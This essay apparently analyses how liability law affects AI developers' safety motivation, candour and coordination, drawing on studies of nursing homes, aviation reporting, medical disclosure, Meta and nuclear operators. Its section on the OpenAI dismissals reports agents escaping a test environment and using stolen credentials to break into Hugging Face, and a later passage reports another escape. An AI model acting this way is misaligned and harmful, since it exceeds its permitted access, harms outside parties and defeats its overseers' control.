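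That split should be treated cautiously, because the researchers had not found it in their earlier analysis, and comparing enough subgroups will usually produce some difference by chance. They also found no significant difference between for-profit and non-profit homes in how well sanctions worked. This counts against a simple version of crowding theory, in which threats should do more damage in organisations with a mission. But a home's legal form may be a poor guide to its manager's motives, and the same may be true of AI companies.

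How inspectors carried out an inspection seemed to matter more than the threat behind it. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite (1994) found that compliance improved more in homes whose managers felt trusted by inspectors. Inspectors had less trust in homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so their distrust may partly have been a response to decline already under way. Still, the result fits Falk and Kosfeld's finding that people give more to someone who trusts them.

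Inspectors could trust staff and still criticize bad care. Braithwaite (1994), in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, compared teams of nursing home inspectors. Compliance rose after visits from teams that made their disapproval of bad care clear but still treated staff with respect. It fell after visits from teams that treated offenders as bad people. Teams that were merely tolerant and understanding had results in between. Disapproval had a stronger effect where the home and the inspectors depended on each other.

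An AI developer on trial for a catastrophe would have no such relationship with the jury, and the victims' lawyers would have good reason to portray its leaders as bad people in order to win punitive damages. Tort law therefore tends to resemble the inspection teams whose visits made compliance worse. The disaster would already have happened by then, but other developers would be watching the trial, and their staff might take the accusations personally.

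Makkai and Braithwaite still say it would be "folly" to conclude that business regulation could work without sanctions. *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite, 2018), which is mostly about ordinary crime, argues that punishment often provokes more defiance than it deters. Braithwaite recommends that authorities start with dialogue and support and become harsher only if those fail, so that people can take pride in obeying the law while knowing that harsher measures will follow if they don't. He describes the evidence for this approach as limited. The approach also assumes that authorities get several chances to respond, which they might not after an AI catastrophe.

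### A hypothesis about people who build AI

In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) apply cognitive evaluation theory to AI developers, by which they mean individual employees rather than companies. They are interested in whether these employees explain and justify their decisions without being asked, for example by documenting why they chose a particular set of training data.

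Nguyen and colleagues propose that sanctions make employees feel less competent, because punishment is a discouraging form of feedback, and less free, because threats put pressure on them. Employees would then lose intrinsic motivation and volunteer fewer explanations. Rewards would do the opposite as long as they did not feel like pressure. Nguyen and colleagues favour one kind of reward, the bug bounty, which pays anyone who finds and reports a fault. Twitter, now X, has offered a bounty for finding bias in an algorithm.

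This is a hypothesis, as the 2024 paper contains no data on how employees respond. It only proposes an experiment in which AI developers would read about imaginary situations with and without rewards and sanctions. Even a clear result would have to be interpreted cautiously, because Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that control backfired more when no real money was at stake.

The proposal also views rewards more favorably than Deci's own research suggests it should. The students who lost interest in the puzzle had been paid for each solution, much as a bug bounty pays for each bug. Praise would be a safer way to make people feel competent. An employee may also document her decisions because she enjoys orderly work, which has little to do with whether she would object to a dangerous release.

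Liability differs from the sanctions in the hypothesis because it falls on the company. If a court ordered Anthropic to pay damages, nobody would necessarily reprimand the engineer who tested the model. How controlled she felt would depend largely on how her managers responded to the threat of a lawsuit.

### Detailed rules and liability after harm

On the face of it, liability should feel less controlling than regulation. A rule that requires 40 specified tests resembles the minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, because it removes the option of doing less. Strict liability leaves the options open and makes the company pay if its choice causes harm. An engineer who invents a better safeguard can use it, and the company benefits if it works. Under the testing rule, the company would gain nothing from her safeguard unless a regulator added it to the list.

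Rules can also lead people to lose sight of what the rules were for, which Braithwaite and colleagues call ritualism. At one very badly run American nursing home, inspectors required staff to write goals into each resident's care plan. The staff chose easy goals, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week", while giving many residents their sleeping pills at eight in the morning.

AI developers could do something similar with the safety frameworks that state laws now require. A company that writes its own framework keeps more control than one that follows a regulator's list, which should help preserve its staff's sense of choice. But because the company can be fined for breaking its promises, its lawyers may advise it to promise less. It could then fully comply with a framework that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

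Doctors' experience suggests that liability after harm can also feel controlling. Malpractice law seldom gives doctors a list of steps to follow, yet Sage and Underhill write that many regard a claim as something close to a criminal accusation. This may be partly because, without a clear rule to follow, a doctor who might face a jury years later never knows whether they have done enough. Ordering another test is one way to cope with that uncertainty.

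Companies also turn liability into internal rules. Even if the law lets a developer choose its own precautions, its lawyers and insurers may dictate them to its engineers. The engineer who has to sign off on a list of tests would be just as unhappy with it if it had come from a regulator. To preserve her motivation, the company could explain what the tests are for and let her help write the list. A legislature can't easily require that, but it could avoid encouraging paperwork for its own sake.

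Underhill argues in *When Extrinsic Incentives Displace Intrinsic Motivation* that crowding out can be avoided, but the remedy has to suit the cause. For liability, the remedies can conflict. If executives treat damages as a price, a lawmaker might want courts to condemn the company as well as make it pay. But if engineers feel that nobody trusts them, more condemnation could worsen the crowding out. The nursing-home inspectors who got the best results condemned bad care without condemning the people who gave it, which would be hard to do in a trial over punitive damages.

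## Legal exposure and candour about danger

An engineer who wants to prevent a disaster can do little unless she can look for dangers and report them. Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and she emails her manager about it. If the model later causes harm, the victims' lawyers can demand the email in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The email could help prove negligence and persuade a jury to add punitive damages, because it is evidence that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

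The company's lawyers can anticipate this. They may ask her to phone instead of writing, to send her results to them first, or to drop a test whose results would be awkward. They may have honest reasons, since early results are often wrong and an alarmed email can look damning years later. But the chief executive may then decide on the release without hearing about the danger.

### When it is cheaper not to know

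In another invented example, one new model in ten has a certain flaw, and a flawed model has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. A test that costs almost nothing would find the flaw. Repairing it would cost $30 million, which is worthwhile because a flawed model causes $50 million of expected harm.

Suppose victims would win in court 90 percent of the time if the company had found the flaw and released the model unrepaired. Its expected damages would be $45 million, so it would repair the model. Because one model in ten has the flaw, testing and any needed repair cost an average of $3 million per model. If the company never ran the test, victims would find it harder to prove fault. If they won only 30 percent of the time, damages would average $1.5 million per model, and the company would save money by not testing.

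Testing becomes cheaper than skipping the test once victims of an untested model would win more than 60 percent of the time. A developer that minds causing harm might test even when skipping the test is cheaper. With a 30 percent chance of losing in court, it would test if its moral weight, *m*, were above about 0.43. With no liability, a company that cared only about money would have no reason to fix the flaw, but also no reason to stop its researchers from finding it.

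### Silence and loss of motive

A company can become less careful in this way even if everyone in it cares as much as before. A chief executive with an *m* of 0.3 who hears that a release has a 3 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster counts the expected harm as a $9 million cost. If her staff tell her about only a tenth of the risk, she counts it as $0.9 million. She will then make the same decision as a fully informed executive with an *m* of 0.03.

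Protecting staff should bring the warnings back quickly if they are only afraid to speak, but a confidential hotline will go unused if they have stopped caring about safety.

Staying silent about danger could also make people care less about safety over time. A researcher who is repeatedly told not to ask a question may stop thinking of it, or leave for a job where she can ask it. New colleagues may come to see writing down a worry as unprofessional. This is an inference from general evidence that incentives affect which values people learn.

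### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation has dealt with this kind of silence for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the high ground. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

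The Federal Aviation Administration started a national safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, and its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn.

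Pilots get only limited protection in return. The FAA does not use a report against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation another way, it can still put it on the pilot's record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and meets other conditions, such as having no violations in the previous five years.

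The number of reports suggests that many people will describe their own mistakes once it is safe to do so. Some do it to protect themselves, as a pilot can when she suspects that a controller noticed her error. That may be a strength of the system, since it gives selfish pilots as well as conscientious ones a reason to report.

The system protects people from a regulator's penalties but not from passengers' lawsuits, although a report without names is of little use to a plaintiff. Anonymity would be harder for AI developers because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of crews fly the same kinds of aircraft. A detailed account of a dangerous test result could easily reveal whose model it was.

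### Telling patients about errors

Lawsuits may do less to keep doctors quiet about errors than doctors themselves often suggest. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 doctors for *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (2006) and found similar attitudes in the two countries, although Canadian doctors face fewer malpractice suits. Shame, or not knowing what to say, can keep doctors quiet even when they have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

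The University of Michigan Health System tested whether a hospital could afford to be open about its errors. In 2001 it began to investigate errors promptly and tell patients what it found. If the care had been unreasonable, it apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If it believed the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended its staff. The programme was fully in place by 2003.

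*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, by Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010), uses records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the periods before and after the program began.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
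| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The hospitals' total liability costs per patient fell by about 60 percent. The programme may not have caused the whole drop. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years, the researchers had no comparison group, and one of them ran the programme. The study is better evidence that openness did not cause the surge in claims many hospitals feared than that it cut costs. It did not measure whether staff reported more errors or cared more about patients.

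Encouraging apologies without the rest of the programme seems to achieve less. Many states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019) that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who do not regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued. An apology may tell patients about an error they would otherwise have missed. At Michigan, the apology could come with an offer of money.

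An AI developer could copy the Michigan approach for harms of ordinary size by telling affected customers what went wrong and offering to pay. If a catastrophe caused losses greater than the developer's assets, the company would have much less to offer, and admitting what went wrong would be much riskier.

### Meta's research on child safety

The most detailed recent evidence of lawyers limiting safety research concerns Meta. In September 2025, six current and former employees told Congress that the company had suppressed research into harm to children, particularly in virtual reality. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, had been a researcher there for six years.

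In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn says that Meta tightened its controls on research after his colleague Frances Haugen disclosed internal research on teenagers in 2021. He says that researchers on sensitive topics had to get an assigned lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. According to him, Meta removed questions about psychological harm from his surveys because it considered the answers too "risky" to know, and had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim ignorance. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he adds that lawyers told researchers who objected that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

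If the account is accurate, these researchers still cared about children's safety. According to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), one of them told a manager that avoiding evidence of harm to children felt wrong, and was told to "swallow that ick". Whistleblower Aid represents the six, so it is not a neutral source.

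Meta denies the allegations, which a spokesperson called "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (Serino, *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*). The company says that privacy rules required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, that it never had a blanket ban on research about them, and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022. It also says that its lawyers never edit results. Sattizahn replies that the child's mother had consented in the disputed case, and that the whistleblowers carried out many of the studies.

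Four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023 give some support to the claim about lawyers. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court describes them in an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In two, researchers pass on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. In another, researchers discuss lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk.

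Such messages are normally confidential under attorney-client privilege, which lets people speak openly to their lawyers. The privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams applied this exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta told Bloomberg Law that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*), and it says that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

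In January 2026, two California courts disagreed with Williams and upheld the privilege for the same four documents, according to the *Brief Amici Curiae* (2026) that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice filed in support of Meta. One court found that the versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. In July the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's order, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to a timeline from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

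The courts disagree about whether the lawyers' advice was misconduct, but there is much less doubt that they gave it, since Williams noted that Meta had not challenged the accuracy of the messages. The documents are therefore good evidence that legal exposure can affect what a company's researchers study and write. They do not establish how much useful research was lost, or whether Meta would have made its products safer if it had known more. Sattizahn himself puts much of the blame on the company's wish to keep people using its products.

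Fear of bad publicity can also keep companies silent about danger. Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, describes a study in which people who gave up Facebook and Instagram for a week became less anxious, depressed and lonely. Meta stopped the study, citing media coverage. Capping damages would not remove that motive.

### Two lessons from the Meta verdicts

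In March 2026, New Mexico won $375 million in civil penalties from Meta for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. The next day, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that the plaintiffs won both cases because of discovery, which gave the New Mexico jurors access to Meta's internal documents and to employee warnings the company had disregarded.

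An AI company could decide to do less research. CNBC's Jonathan Vanian, whom Currier quotes, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in studying their models' effects after Meta had begun to restrict its own researchers. He adds that such work can become a liability. *Architectural Negligence* argues that plaintiffs could also use OpenAI's system card, the document in which it describes a model's risks and safeguards, against the company. Anthropic has warned its investors of a similar risk from its public statements.

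But a company could also conclude that it should stop reassuring the public about dangers its researchers have found. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said that Meta's internal findings seemed to contradict how it portrayed itself. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that Meta's and TikTok's public claims about safety consistently differed from their internal data. A developer that had published the dangers it found would be harder to accuse of deception, though a jury might still find that it should have acted on them.

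### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

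In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they wrote an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying the company's statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

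OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it did not dismiss them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It has not said publicly exactly what they did.

Nobody has shown any link between the dismissals and liability. A break-in at another company's servers could lead to lawsuits, so lawyers may have wanted to control what outsiders learned about it. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect trade secrets or security details, or it may have been enforcing a reasonable rule. The case is relevant because the remaining researchers may now hesitate to share worrying results. If they do, the company will learn less about its models, whatever its reasons were for the dismissals.

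### Records that protect a developer

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that a responsible developer can also lower its legal exposure by documenting how it manages risk. To defend itself against a negligence claim, a developer has to show that it took reasonable care, which is difficult without records of what it tested and how it responded.

Kierans and colleagues' main legal example is a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues infer that a court could likewise expect AI developers to follow a respected voluntary standard even if most of them ignore it. They propose the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology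 as a possible standard. The institute's guidance on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

They go too far in saying that a company without such a plan would be liable for any damage that followed, because victims would still have to prove that the missing plan contributed to the harm. But a company that publicly commits to a standard makes it easier for a plaintiff to argue that the standard is reasonable.

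Kierans and colleagues also draw on the nuclear industry, citing interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of governance could significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. In Japan before the Fukushima disaster, operators and officials went through formal compliance procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". These are case studies and opinions, and nobody has compared the legal costs of AI companies that keep good records with those of companies that do not.

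The argument applies to dangers that a company can fix. A record that engineers found a flaw is good evidence of care if the company then repaired it, and good evidence of fault if the company released the model anyway. Keeping written records is therefore safest for a company that intends to act on what it learns, so liability would reward a sincere safety motive.

Frontier developers also face dangers that nobody knows how to remove, such as a model that may hide its objectives. An honest record will include some of these dangers alongside the decision to release the model, and jurors may react to that record as angrily as they do to a carmaker's cost comparison. The developer's best protection may be to record why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable and what it did to limit that risk, but it cannot be sure that a jury will agree the risk was acceptable.

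### What decides whether people speak

Stronger attorney-client privilege would help with some of this and worsen the rest. The Chamber of Commerce argues that companies will avoid asking for legal advice if they cannot count on it staying confidential. But privilege protects conversations with lawyers, so it gives a company a reason to route safety research through its legal department, where fewer engineers will see it. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blackburn and other senators relayed an allegation that the company had used privilege to conceal research (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025).

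Congress took a different approach for hospitals in 2005, when it let them send reports about errors to approved patient safety organisations and barred plaintiffs from obtaining those reports in most cases. Plaintiffs can still obtain the patient's medical record. A similar law for AI could protect an engineer's analysis of a near miss while leaving test results and system logs available to victims. Companies would have an incentive to put as much as possible in the protected reports, so a legislature would need to define narrowly what belonged in them.

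Whistleblower laws protect people whose company ignores their warnings. California's 2025 AI law forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who disclose a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. Even a good law may not stop a company from telling its employees less so that they have less to disclose. According to Sattizahn, Meta responded to Haugen's disclosures by closing internal discussion groups and making it harder for teams to share data.

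A legislature can also reduce the legal advantage of not knowing about a danger. It creates that advantage when it makes duties depend on actual knowledge. The senators say that Meta's legal staff cited a wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using its products. Under ordinary negligence, a developer can be liable for a danger it should have discovered, as the tugboat owner was for missing storm warnings that a radio would have picked up. Under strict liability, victims can recover their losses without proving what the developer knew, although its knowledge could still affect punitive damages.

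In practice, it is hard to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it. The European Commission proposed a solution in its AI Liability Directive, which it abandoned in 2025. If a company refused a court order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, the court would have presumed that the company had been careless unless it could prove otherwise. A court could apply the same presumption to a developer that skipped a standard safety test. In the invented example, that could raise the victims' chance of winning above 60 percent, which would make running the test cheaper than skipping it.

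## Protecting careful companies from careless rivals

A company that tests its models thoroughly and fixes the problems it finds will often release them later than a rival that does neither. If the rival wins its customers in the meantime, the careful company loses revenue and the public is hardly any safer, because the rival's model is on the market anyway. People at the careful company may begin to wonder what their caution achieves. A liability law that covered both companies would make carelessness expensive for the rival too, which could help the careful company stay committed to safety.

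Companies in most industries compete hard without cutting many corners on safety. In a talk called *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, the philosopher Amanda Askell says the market, liability law and regulation usually give companies reasons to make safe products. If these are too weak, she argues, competition can push spending on safety below what is best for society. Each company might then be willing to be careful only if its rivals are too.

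### People who cooperate if others do

Economists call people conditional cooperators if they will make sacrifices for the common good when others do too. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give to a shared project for each amount that others might give. About half gave more when others gave more, and just under a third gave nothing regardless.

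Some people who run AI companies describe themselves in similar terms. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had been slow to build humanoid robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real. He then decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and went ahead at full speed.

If a law bound everyone, a developer like this would lose less by being careful, because careless rivals would gain less from his caution. That alone would not change his motive. But he might also mind being careless more than before, since he could no longer tell himself that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway. In that case the law would strengthen his own commitment to safety, an effect known as crowding in.

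### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each earn 10 when they are equally careful or equally careless. If only one is careless, it takes 4 from the other. One of the companies is mission-driven. Carelessness costs it 5 in conscience if its rival is careful, and 2 if the rival is careless too. The rival has no such qualms. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
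|---|---|---|
| Mission-driven company is careful | 10 and 10 | 6 and 14 |
| Mission-driven company is careless | 9 and 6 | 8 and 10 |

(The mission-driven company's result comes first in each cell, after subtracting the cost to its conscience.)

The rival does better by being careless whatever the mission-driven company does. The mission-driven company would prefer to be careful if its rival were too, since care would then give it 10 and carelessness 9. But it can see that the rival will be careless, in which case carelessness gives it 8 and care only 6, so both companies end up careless.

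Under a liability law, a careless company expects to pay damages and a careful one does not. If the expected damages are above 4, they exceed what the rival gains by being careless, so the rival becomes careful. The mission-driven company does too, even if the law has eliminated all of its own commitment to safety. If the expected damages are only 1, both companies stay careless and each is 1 worse off.

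| Expected damages | Conscience intact | Conscience erased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both careless | Both careless |
| 3 | Only the rival careless | Both careless |
| 5 | Both careful | Both careful |

In this game, crowding out changes the outcome only if expected damages are between 2 and 4. In that range, the mission-driven company is at a disadvantage even if it stays committed to safety. When expected damages are 3, for example, it earns 6 while its careless rival keeps 11, and its investors may not accept that for long.

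If the damages are high enough to make the rival careful, the mission-driven company would feel worse about being careless (5 instead of 2). But it would no longer need that extra motive to take precautions a court can check. The motive could still matter for precautions that no court would notice were missing, such as an engineer spending another week on a test nobody had asked for.

If both companies are mission-driven, however, each would be careful if it trusted the other to be. With these numbers, a company needs to think there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will be careful. Expected damages of just 1 lower that threshold to one-third, so even weak liability could help two well-meaning companies that do not quite trust each other. But if the law also halved the guilt they felt about being careless, each would do better by being careless even if it were certain the other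 would be careful (10.5 against 10). Weak liability is therefore both more useful and more dangerous in an industry where most companies sincerely care about safety.

### Punishing other people's carelessness

People may cooperate under a penalty because they fear it or because they expect it to make others cooperate, and it is hard to tell which from their behaviour alone. Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi separated the two effects in *Punishing Free Riders* (2007), using games in which students in Japan could contribute to a group or keep their money. Even students who could not be punished themselves contributed more when they knew that others would be punished for not contributing, so they must have been responding to what they now expected of the others.

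This result is the best experimental support for the idea that liability could protect a careful company's motive, and it held whether the other players or the experimenters did the punishing. But the students played each game once, for modest sums, and could trust what the experimenters told them about the punishment. An AI company would have to judge for itself whether courts would make a careless rival pay.

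Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova studied weakly enforced rules in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (2008). They told players the minimum each was supposed to contribute and backed it with incentives too small to make a selfish person comply. When they raised the stated minimum without changing the incentives, people contributed more. A rule can evidently influence people through the standard it sets as well as the penalty for breaking it, perhaps because the standard affects what they expect from others.

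Contributions fell over repeated rounds, however, and an unexpected increase in the minimum raised them only temporarily. The state AI laws could lose their effect in a similar way, since their fines are small for the companies they cover. Developers might at first expect the laws to make every company follow a safety framework, then lose that confidence once they see a competitor ignore its own.

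### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied records of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of the plants had reported their own violations to the government and committed to finding and correcting future problems. Short and Toffel wanted to know which of these plants kept that commitment.

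Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it.

These findings fit a mixed view of crowding. Closely inspecting a whole industry seems to help companies keep a promise, while threatening them to get the promise seems to make them less likely to keep it. But Short and Toffel could not assign threats at random. Companies that volunteered may have cared more from the start, and regulators may have threatened the ones they already distrusted.

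Several AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, which seems a good sign, but there has been much less outside inspection. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developers mostly write, carry out and enforce these policies themselves. A company that wants to keep its promises has little way of knowing whether its competitors are keeping theirs.

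### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor, and part of its core melted. Barkett and colleagues describe a plant where staff had improvised workarounds for small faults for years, until the workarounds became normal practice.

American nuclear companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees called his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include engineers from other companies. It grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives. Poor grades can also raise a company's premiums at the industry's mutual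 insurer.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the owner's board that the company had managed the plant badly, and senior executives left. Rees's account suggests that INPO was more effective when backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

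The operators also shared some financial liability. Since 1975, federal law had required them all to contribute, by up to $5 million per reactor, if an accident at one plant cost more than its own insurance covered. Yet they did not set up INPO until four years later, after an accident had frightened them. The contributions were small at the time, so this does not rule out an effect from larger ones.

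Plants became more reliable in the following years, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. Most nuclear companies were local monopolies, so a company that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a less careful company in the next state. AI developers, by contrast, would be inspecting competitors who could take their customers within weeks.

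### What AI companies will do alone

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its safety framework in February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It kept some measures only as recommendations for the whole industry. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", which is how the mission-driven company in the game might reason.

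OpenAI has since accepted some burdens that its closest competitor did not share. In August it paused some training of its most advanced models and introduced safety monitoring that used about 20 percent more computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so it had its own reasons to slow down. It paused again in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and later said this had come "at a real competitive cost".

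That month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the leading companies slow down together, in three steps. First, independent evaluators would get employee-like access to each company, which Anthropic committed to whether or not others did. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's S-1, which says that the company will accept evaluators even if no other company does, but that the rest has to apply to the whole industry.

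On November 30, Amodei went a little further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing a legal limit on how quickly developers can use AI to build better AI. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes.

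The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly measures conditional cooperation. Anthropic says, in effect, that it would accept a wait at least four times as long if its competitors had to wait too. Less flattering explanations are that a company proposing a strict law may expect a weaker one to pass, and that Anthropic's own short wait may have cost it very little. Its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

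Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety. When people take a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a careful company's advantage in recruiting makes up for some of the speed it loses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates will give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear.

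### A shared limit on capability

In late November, OpenAI suggested that developers measure their progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Models that predict better tend to be more capable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on a limit and not go past it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He published OpenAI's own scores, though he knew they would help competitors see how advanced its models were.

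Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed shared limits on November 30, arguing that careful companies would otherwise fall behind. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says he is "responding in kind". Each company gave its main competitor something useful, and Anthropic did so because OpenAI had. This small example of conditional cooperation happened without any liability.

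A binding limit will be much harder. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches them skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could stay under the limit and still make its models far more capable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the two companies also split text into pieces differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

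Without verification or penalties, each company can rely only on the other's word. That may be enough for two sincere companies that trust each other, but it does not restrain a third that does not care about safety. Companies may also need government help because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult.

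Critics doubt that the companies should be designing these rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit that froze every company's position would benefit the leader. This objection applies less to liability, because a company cannot use it to stop a careful newcomer from catching up.

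### Making companies pay for each other's disasters

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, which is meant to get AI companies to watch one another as nuclear operators do. If a company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers that go bankrupt.

Suppose five developers are worth $100 billion each and one causes $400 billion of damage. Today its victims could recover at most a quarter of their losses. Under Friedman's proposal, the other four companies would pay the remaining $300 billion, divided according to how risky each company was, using a formula based on things like computing power and revenue from AI. Their average share would be $75 billion.

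The company that caused the disaster would still lose no more than the $100 billion it was worth, so sharing the rest gives it no extra financial reason to be careful. But the other four would have a great deal to lose from its carelessness, which gives them a reason to try to prevent it. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, to insure one another with better terms for safer companies, and to share tools for controlling AI that they might otherwise keep to themselves.

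Suppose each company in the two-company game expects to pay 2 towards the other's disasters whenever the other is careless. A company can't reduce that payment by being careful itself, so each would still be careless if it acted alone. But the rival now earns 8 when both are careless and would earn 10 if both were careful, so it has a reason to sign an enforceable safety agreement, where before it had none.

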